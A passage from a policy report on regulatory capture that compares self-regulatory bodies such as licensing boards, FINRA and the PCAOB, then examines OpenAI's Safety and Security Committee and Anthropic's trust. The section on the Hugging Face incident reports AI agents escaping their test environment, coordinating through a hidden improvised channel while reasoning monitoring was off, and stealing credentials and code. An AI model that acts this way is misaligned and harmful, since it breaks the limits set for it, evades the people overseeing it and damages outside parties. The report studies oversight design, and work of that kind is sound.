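| Fishery Sector IX | Members, led by the largest owner | Members | Boat and dealer reports | Fines, stop-fishing orders, expulsion | Very little | NMFS, by withdrawing approval |
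| NASD, early 1990s | Securities firms, including on local disciplinary panels | Member firms and the market it owned | Firms' records and trading data | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Penalties | SEC |
| FINRA, 2026 | At least half public governors | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Documents, testimony, trading records | Fines, bars, expulsion | Brokers' disciplinary records | SEC and the courts |
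| Responsible Care before 2005 | Chemical executives | Member firms | Firms' assessments of themselves | Expulsion, never used | Progress reports | Nobody |
| INPO | Utility executives, with expert staff | Member utilities | Plants and staff, during visits | Poor grades, dearer insurance | No grades or evaluations | NRC can act against a plant |
| Boeing's certification unit | Boeing employees | Boeing | The company's designs and tests | Refusal to approve | Nothing | FAA |
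| University ethics boards | Mostly the university's researchers | The university | Study plans and researchers' reports | Changes, refusal, suspension | Usually nothing | FDA and OHRP can penalise them |

A body's formal powers do not predict how well it resists capture. The NASD could expel dealers, but dealers still influenced whom it punished. INPO could not fine anyone, yet it helped force out a utility's chairman. The effect of a single design feature is easier to judge by comparing similar bodies that differ in it, or one industry before and after it changed. State licensing boards come closest to allowing the first comparison, and American auditing the second.

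### Public members on licensing boards

American states license doctors, barbers and many other workers through boards that decide who may practise and discipline those who break the rules. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor, counted 1,790 of these boards in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). The law required 85% of them to have a majority of members active in the profession. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* points out that the boards also lack the agency oversight that self-regulatory organisations like FINRA operate under.

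The North Carolina dental board consisted of one hygienist, one public member and six dentists elected by other dentists. Starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Most of the complaints that led to the letters came from dentists and concerned the non-dentists' low prices. Few mentioned harm to customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with suppressing competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was immune from antitrust law.

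The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the dental board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). If active members of the profession hold a controlling number of seats on a state board, the board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. An official who does not work in the profession must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. A power of review that nobody uses is not enough. Justice Alito objected in dissent that states had always staffed these boards with practitioners, and that the majority had not said how many members amount to control.

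The ruling gives states a reason to add public members or real supervision, but only where a board shuts out competitors. Antitrust law applies much less to a board that is lenient with its own licence holders. Allensworth describes both faults in *The Licensing Racket* (2025), for which she spent years watching boards in Tennessee. Those boards pursued unlicensed rivals keenly and often gave professionals with records of serious misconduct another chance.

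Adding a few public members to a lenient medical board, or tightening state control over it, may not make it stricter. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), by Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen, compared state medical boards from 1993 to 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff, or were organisationally independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often. Neither public oversight nor political control of the budget made a detectable difference. However, more frequent discipline is not always better, and states may differ in how many bad doctors they have.

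One reason public members disappoint may be that they rely on staff. Suppose a medical board must decide whether a surgeon's error was negligent. Staff have already chosen which complaints reach the board, and another surgeon has written the expert opinion. A public member who suspects leniency has no independent way to check either, and will probably defer to the doctors on the board. Public members would be in a stronger position if they had their own adviser and the right to see the complaints that staff dismissed. How they are appointed also matters, as critics of FINRA's nominating committee argue.

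### Auditing after Enron

Congress replaced self-regulation in auditing altogether. From the late 1970s, American accounting firms checked one another's work through their profession's peer review programme. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean report to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Later that year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

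The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members, only two of whom may be accountants. PCAOB employees inspect a selection of audits every year at firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years at smaller firms. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, set at $306.0 million for 2026 (SEC, 2026). An audit firm therefore cannot punish the PCAOB by withholding money, whereas the old reviewers were firms that would need a review themselves.

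The new PCAOB inspections seem to tell good auditors from bad ones better than peer review did. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared both kinds of report with four signs of audit quality: unusual accounting adjustments, later corrections to the accounts, profits that only just met analysts' forecasts, and the auditor's readiness to warn that a client might fail. The PCAOB's reports distinguished better from worse auditors on these measures, but there was no evidence that peer review opinions did.

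Companies that hire auditors appear to have put more weight on peer reviews than on the PCAOB's reports. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005) that audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after poor ones. Lennox and Pittman (2009) found that clients did not regard the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of quality, and that peer reviews became less informative once the PCAOB took over part of their scope.

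These findings are compatible. Clients may learn little from an accurate inspection, because the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects them within a year. Some companies may also not want the strictest auditor. But the clients' behaviour is a reason to doubt that peer review was worthless.

The evidence is less clear on audits themselves than on reports. The PCAOB gave Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, its confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013, and could remove private details from his work but not block his results. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* gives a fairly favourable account of his findings. Chien and Lin's *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board’s operation* studied American companies from 1999 to 2012, using accounting adjustments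 to judge audit quality. It found no significant difference between clients of the four largest firms and other clients once the PCAOB was operating. Small firms could have improved, and many weak ones did leave the market, but the large firms could also have got worse.

Löhlein reviewed the research in 2016 and thought it was still unclear whether and how inspections improve auditors' work. Comparing the years before and after 2002 cannot settle the question, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced the inspections that year, also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Andersen's collapse had also frightened the whole profession.

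### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB's design protects it from audit firms much better than from the government. The SEC approves its budget and chooses its members, and it has recently used both powers. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported cuts to pay and staff after the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a planned budget of $350 million, which the SEC must still approve. That is about 12% below the 2025 budget. The drop in actual spending is smaller, because the board was already spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget, as a board member noted in *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* (2025).

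The SEC has also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms, and retired in 2019 (SEC, 2026). In August 2026 the PCAOB was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It had also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

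That month the board published its latest inspections of the four largest firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024, and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) argues that chance cannot explain the overall fall and that better auditing probably does not explain all of it. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate for 2025 would have been about 14 to 17%.

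The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can contest a draft report in private, and a law firm had recently advised that there had never been a better time to do so. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post acknowledges that this explanation is speculative. The firms had been improving for two years, and inspectors may have picked easier audits in 2025. To establish capture, someone would need to see the draft reports and learn who asked for changes, but the law keeps both confidential.

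The PCAOB still has real powers. In November 2026 it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one for the global audit networks (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). But an industry that cannot influence a regulator through votes or fees can lobby the officials who control the regulator's budget and appointments. Independent funding does not prevent that unless the amount is also hard to cut.

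### Information from someone else

In several of the earlier cases, better information probably limited capture more than new members did. The Pacific groundfish fleet has monitors on every trip, and two outside economists used price data to expose the Nasdaq dealers. In contrast, INPO and the NRC both missed the hole at Davis-Besse while relying on the operator's account of its own plant.

An inspector's source of information must be independent of the firm, and the firm must not know exactly where the inspector will look. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees hired by KPMG were involved in the leak, and KPMG staff revised their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The PCAOB had excellent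 legal access to KPMG's files, but the leak made some of what it saw unreliable.

Independent information can also shift the dispute to the information itself. Once scientists' figures limited the fishery councils' choices, fishermen had more reason to attack the figures. A regulator then needs enough expertise of its own to tell valid objections from merely self-serving ones.

### Penalties that leave less to the committee

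A penalty fixed in advance makes it harder for an enforcement committee to go easy on a friend, but it leaves discretion over whether to look for a breach. In New England, automatic quota deductions weren't applied to Carlos Rafael's falsely recorded catch for years because nobody had measured the excess.

Fixed penalties may make a body less willing to find breaches. Van Koten cites a model by Javier Núñez in which SROs have an incentive to cover up the violations they detect. If the only penalty would ruin a member, a committee that thinks it excessive can decide that the evidence is weak. Automatic penalties that start small and rise with each repeat breach give the committee less reason to do so. None of the earlier cases compared such a scale with committee discretion, so the argument for it rests mostly on logic.

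### Publication and its side effects

Publishing records lets outsiders notice a pattern, even one they cannot explain. Nobody would be asking about the sudden fall in deficiencies reported by the PCAOB if the law did not require it to publish inspection reports. FINRA's broker database likewise let economists count repeat offenders.

A published rate can mislead, however, because it falls both when firms improve and when inspectors become lenient. Outsiders would need to know how many findings staff proposed, how many were kept, and why the rest were dropped to tell the difference. A body could publish this information without naming the firms. That would preserve some of the candour that INPO gains from secrecy, though people in a small industry might easily guess the firms' identities.

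### Protection from removal

Congress originally let the SEC remove a PCAOB member only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down this protection because the SEC's commissioners were themselves protected from removal by the president, which left the board too far from his control. The SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will. It removed the chairman in 2021 under a Democratic president and replaced most of the board under a Republican one.

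Members have reason to avoid offending anyone who can dismiss them at any time. Secure tenure reduces that pressure, but it also protects a member who has grown too close to the industry, so its value depends on who was appointed. The power to refuse reappointment is a less obvious form of control, as Hans Radtke found on the Pacific fishery council. A long single term would avoid this, but the body would lose experienced members.

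### When the government can step in

In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the threat of government action makes an SRO strict, but this depends on the government seeing how strict the SRO is before acting. Van Koten tested experimentally what happens when the government cannot see this. He recruited 216 participants in Prague and assigned each the role of the SRO or the government. Over ten rounds, randomly matched pairs chose at the same time what share of suspicious reports to investigate. The table gives the payoffs in the basic version, with the SRO's members first and their clients second.

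| | Government investigates none | Government investigates 32% | Government investigates 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO investigates none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO investigates 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO investigates 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Both sides would do well if the SRO investigated 67% and the government investigated none, with payoffs of 11 and 13. But an unobserved SRO could then cut its rate to 32% and get 17. A government that expects this will investigate 32% itself, and the SRO's best response is to stop investigating altogether. The government then has to raise its rate to 67%. At that point neither side can gain by changing its rate alone, though they get only 8 and 6.

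Fewer than half of the pairs chose this outcome in the first three rounds, but 75 to 85% did by the last few. In the companion experiment by Van Koten and Ortmann, where the government could see the SRO's choice first, no pair ended up with this outcome.

The experiment is good evidence that people learn to respond to these incentives, but it cannot show that real regulators face them, because the payoffs came from the model. Participants also changed partners from round to round, whereas the SEC and FINRA deal with each other for decades and can build reputations. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of a government backstop that only duplicates the SRO's work. If the government will investigate the members anyway, the SRO has less reason to do so, which is why van Koten would have the government check the SRO instead.

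Field evidence also comes from the Netherlands, where Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer studied all 8,655 firms that sold or advised on products such as mortgages and insurance in 2010. Firms could join an SRO, which had to report serious violations to the financial regulator, or any of 16 trade associations, which had no such duty. Each firm answered a compulsory questionnaire about itself, and the regulator's software used the answers to count breaches of 12 rules. Firms averaged about one breach.

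Members of self-regulatory organizations had about 10% fewer breaches than similar non-members. Trade association members had no significant direct advantage, but they took 53% more voluntary steps, such as attending training or asking an expert for an audit, and each extra step was associated with 5% fewer breaches. The researchers conclude that self-regulation can work without much government involvement, though it works in a different way.

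Their results support only a modest version of this claim. The indirect benefit of joining a trade association was about 2%. When the researchers matched association members with otherwise identical non-members, the two groups had about the same number of breaches. SRO members had fewer breaches than their matched non-members but also took fewer voluntary steps, which fits the worry that pressure from above displaces voluntary effort. Among firms that opened in 2010, SRO membership made no significant difference, though only 120 of them had joined.

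The measure is also weak because the SRO gave the questionnaire to its own members, some of whom may have become better at answering it rather than at following the rules. The researchers could not rule out that more careful firms chose to join.

A government regulator with full legal powers over a self-regulatory organization (SRO) may not use them. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* argues that federal agencies defer to the SROs they oversee in securities, futures trading and electricity, and that courts then defer to the agencies. A firm or customer who challenges an SRO's decision may therefore never get a fresh review from anyone outside the industry. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, but courts still give weight to an agency's technical judgement.

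### A board inside one company

Rival firms in an SRO have an interest in one another's conduct, which is one of the main forces that can keep the SRO honest. A safety board within a single company, such as those at AI developers, lacks this check. Its members and the staff they question may all gain if a product launches on time, especially if they own shares. The likely captor is the company's own management, which often chooses the board's members, pays them and decides what they see.

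Boeing's certification unit and the university ethics boards are therefore better precedents than FINRA or INPO. Boeing's experience suggests that concerns can get lost within the company unless employees can take them directly to someone outside, and that banning open retaliation is not enough if managers still set those employees' salaries. The most useful rule from the ethics boards is that the institution cannot overrule a board's refusal. The rule binds universities because federal law backs it, but a company that adopts it voluntarily can usually repeal it.

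Public members could help an internal board, but only if management does not select them and they have their own technical staff. Executives could less easily threaten a budget fixed for several years than one they approve annually. Direct access to test results and to the engineers who produced them would make the board less dependent on management's summaries. Instead of using fines, the company could set conditions in advance that would automatically stop a launch unless the board voted to resume it. Someone other than the launch team would have to decide whether those conditions had been met, or the rule would fail as the quota deduction did in Sector IX.

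An internal board has some advantages. It has only one organisation to watch, and it may see a problem months before any outsider could. It also does not face the antitrust limits that may apply when competitors punish one another. But a member who resigns in protest can refer the matter to a regulator only if one exists with the power to act, and confidentiality terms may prevent the member from explaining the resignation publicly.

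Protection from removal is the hardest feature to reproduce. Whoever controls the company can generally replace the board's members or rewrite its charter. A separate controlling entity helps only if its directors are independent of the executives. A contract, a court order or a statute could require notice to a public authority before any such change, so the authority would learn of a conflict between the board and management in time to intervene.

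## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an internal Safety and Security Committee that can stop it from releasing a model. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee will keep its powers. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so public evidence about its work comes mainly from legal agreements, testimony at a 2026 trial and a serious security incident that summer.

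### The dismissal that failed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to attract capital. The nonprofit's board controlled both. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left.

Employees forced the reversal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Investors were considering suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis critical of the company's plans by lawyers and a former employee. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

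The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. A safety committee that blocked a lucrative model could meet similar resistance, especially from employees who own shares, though it would probably be milder. Delaying a product by a few weeks is far less drastic than removing a popular chief executive, and the 2023 board made its position worse by explaining so little in public.

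### From advice to a veto

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, the same month that both leaders of its team working on controlling more capable future systems left. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Jan Leike, accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The publication Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left.

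OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would consist of Altman, three other directors and five senior employees, so six of its nine members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

After a 90-day review, the board reorganized the committee in September 2024. Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) that Altman had left the committee. The employees left too. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired army general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed any safety concerns.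 It had already reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model.

Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In the version completed in October 2025, the nonprofit keeps the committee and controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

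### What the 2025 agreements settle

OpenAI's undertakings are in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in a similar list of conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table applies the six design questions to these undertakings.

| Design question | Terms agreed in October 2025 | Not public |
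|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it? | Nonprofit directors; the chair cannot sit on the company's board | Rules for choosing and removing members |
| Who pays for it? | The company must supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge | The support agreement, and any budget for the committee |
| What can it see? | The chair can attend all company board meetings and receives the directors' information | Which incidents employees must report to the committee, and how soon |
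| What can it impose? | Safety measures, up to halting a release | The contract that gives it a right of approval |
| What does it publish? | It has no duty to publish; the company must report yearly on its mission | Its decisions and reasons |
| Who can overrule or replace it? | California must have advance notice of material changes to its authority | The board resolution that defines that authority |

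The 2024 announcement left it unclear whether the committee could stop a release without the full board. The California memorandum gives the committee the authority to require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. It does not require a vote of the full board, so the committee can apparently act alone. However, the memorandum also ties the committee's right of approval to "current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority, and that resolution could contain a right of appeal to the board.

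The committee's power over training and internal use is less clear. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include training and could include deployment to OpenAI's own staff. But the only drastic measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. The committee might be able to order a pause in training as a lesser "mitigation measure", or OpenAI might argue that the committee's veto begins only when a model is ready for customers.

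OpenAI's own safety rules have a similar gap. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, also covers models used inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the first that largely applies to models deployed externally, but it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety law.

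Neither attorney general's terms specify who can remove a committee member. The nonprofit's board created the committee, so it can presumably change the membership. In late 2025 everyone on that board except Kolter was also a director of the company, and Altman sat on both boards. California must receive advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but replacing its members would not change that authority. Delaware's broader condition requires notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a new chair.

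Shareholders also have a little leverage, because they can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. A director removed from the company's board this way could still serve on the nonprofit's board and its safety committee.

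### Two formal delays

Kolter gave the fullest public account of the committee's work in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity's purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had held up releases in many other cases. He said the committee had met no pushback.

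This testimony partly answers a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Two delays are evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why, and the number of releases it reviewed is not public. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

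The trial also produced complaints about earlier years. Former board members, including Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, described concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). The case was not about the committee, so the verdict does not settle how well the committee works.

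OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after classing its cyber capabilities as "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The framework contained no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI still had not added them when it classified Astra, and was improvising protections such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee would approve its framework for judging launches, so the committee shares responsibility for the omission.

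*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The committee presumably cleared the model, then, but its reasons and any conditions it set are not public.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not supposed to be able to contact one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through an improvised channel. Around 700 joined the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

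OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. The timeline compiled by Not For Private Gain begins on 12 May, when agents started using an internal message board. One team noticed them that month but did not understand what their activity meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The software that monitors agents' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

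Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it knew in June that agents were evading their restrictions and let the tests continue, it made a serious misjudgement. If it did not know, employees either failed to recognise the danger or had no duty to report it. Similarly, some members of Boeing's certification unit knew about the weaknesses of MCAS, but the FAA did not.

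The incident also exposes a weakness in the committee's design. Its clearest power is over releases, but these agents did their damage before OpenAI released the model to anyone. A university ethics board must approve an experiment before it begins. An equivalent rule at OpenAI would require the committee's approval before the company trained or tested a model with dangerous capabilities, at least above some threshold.

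None of this establishes capture, because there is no evidence that the committee knew of the danger and held back for the company's benefit. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It is not public whether the committee required either step, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to the TechCrunch report.

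A staff shortage could make such failures more likely. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee can consult OpenAI's safety teams, but those teams work for the executives whose decisions it reviews.

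### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as people intend, and helped develop a standard method of training them with human feedback. He will attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

Christiano's views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that outsiders should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The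 committee publishes so little that its record is hard to judge by that standard.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, stated in a footnote that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his ties to OpenAI, but it also deprives the agency of his expertise. It does not restrict his work on OpenAI's committee, and the announcement does not address any financial interest he may have in the company.

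Christiano's appointment gives the nonprofit two directors who do not sit on the company's board, as Delaware required by late October 2026. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet named the second. It had also objected that two directors who joined both boards in July ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Christiano makes the committee more expert and independent, but one part-time member cannot do the work of a staff.

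### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. On 8 October they published a letter to the board, the committee and two other internal bodies. The letter cannot have caused the dismissals, which came first, but the researchers had raised safety concerns before.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups and denied leaking intellectual property,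 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denied firing the three safety researchers over their concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It agreed with the researchers that the industry should keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

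The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the researchers wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. If so, executives would have known about at least some of the contacts they later objected to. But permission to talk to an outside group does not cover every document an employee might share with it, and OpenAI has not published its findings, which it may have legitimate reasons to keep private.

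Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could keep the committee from learning about problems that managers have missed or played down. It depends on employees to report such problems, and the researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The committee could check this by reviewing the investigation and asking safety staff in private whether they feel free to approach it. It is not publicly known whether the committee has done either, or whether it was consulted before the dismissals.

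### How much confidence the structure deserves

OpenAI has arguably fixed some of the faults that weakened earlier bodies. Boeing employed the people who certified its aircraft, whereas no OpenAI employee has sat on the committee since 2024. The committee's chair has no vote on the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

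The agreements with the states also make the committee harder to abolish than a purely voluntary one. California's memorandum can end only with both sides' consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The committee therefore has some government backing, though it is weaker than the backing a university ethics board gets from federal law and specialised inspectors.

The attorneys general are charity regulators with no comparable staff for judging AI models. Under the memorandum, California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain structural changes, such as a change of control or mission, but not to review a model the committee has cleared. In Van Koten's experiments, oversight worked best when the government could see how strictly the self-regulatory body was acting. The attorneys general could ask how strict the committee is at their regular meetings with OpenAI,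 but the public cannot tell whether they do.

The nonprofit's finances may also bias the committee towards faster releases. The nonprofit holds shares in the company and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could influence the committee's decisions on releases. The money is for charitable work, so members do not gain personally, but they may still persuade themselves that a successful launch serves the mission.

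### Treating safety staff like an independent agency

A board committee gets most of its information from the employees below it. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Caputo (2024) proposed protecting those employees the way American law protects some government agencies from the president. His main example is the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself with interest on securities instead of asking Congress for money.

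Caputo focused on two groups at OpenAI as they stood in 2024. The Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive consulted the board and then appointed the advisory group, whose membership rotated every year. If the group decided that a risk was not serious, the board might never hear of it. The board therefore relied on people chosen by the chief executive for the information it needed to oversee him.

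He proposed that the board ratify appointments to these groups, that members be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He acknowledged that this would slow decisions and take money from useful products, and that the Supreme Court has become hostile to independent agencies. That hostility matters less for a company. The court struck down PCAOB members' protection from removal because that protection limited the president's constitutional authority, and no such rule prevents a company from limiting its own chief executive.

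The proposal needs more detail. A rule that allowed dismissal only for cause might not have protected the three researchers dismissed in October 2026, because OpenAI says it had cause. Someone other than their managers, perhaps the committee or an outside arbitrator, would have to judge the evidence. The rule would also have to cover pay and assignments, since Boeing's managers could still penalise certification staff through salaries after Congress banned interference.

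Independent funding for the committee looks affordable. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Fifty technical staff at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of that minimum. But the nonprofit's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so it would have to sell some shares and set the proceeds aside to meet Caputo's condition.

Job security for staff would not have prevented every failure in the Hugging Face incident, because the employees who first saw agents exchanging messages did not grasp the danger. An independent team with access to the test logs might have noticed it, and could have told the committee without a manager's permission. Evidence from medicine modestly supports the idea, since licensing boards that were organisationally independent of state government disciplined doctors more often.

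The proposal would protect less against a revolt like that of November 2023. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that internal safety bodies will not survive unless the company's basic structure contains a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo concludes that AI developers would still need outside regulation. The protections would last longer if OpenAI added them to its memorandum with California, because it could not then repeal them on its own.

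## Internal safety oversight at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an independent trust that elects most of its directors. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether models are safe enough to develop and release, under a policy that the company wrote itself. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own executives and has disclosed much less about how they work.

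### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects as well as stockholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry no economic rights but generally let it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

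Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of an appointment. Investors therefore have no direct say in the choice, but executives have some say, and the public cannot tell how much.

The trust has also had trouble keeping experts on AI risk. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute and later joined OpenAI's board, in 2026. Jason Matheny left over a potential conflict of interest. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for having replaced neither by the end of May 2024. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust still looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

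The trust acts mainly through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would.

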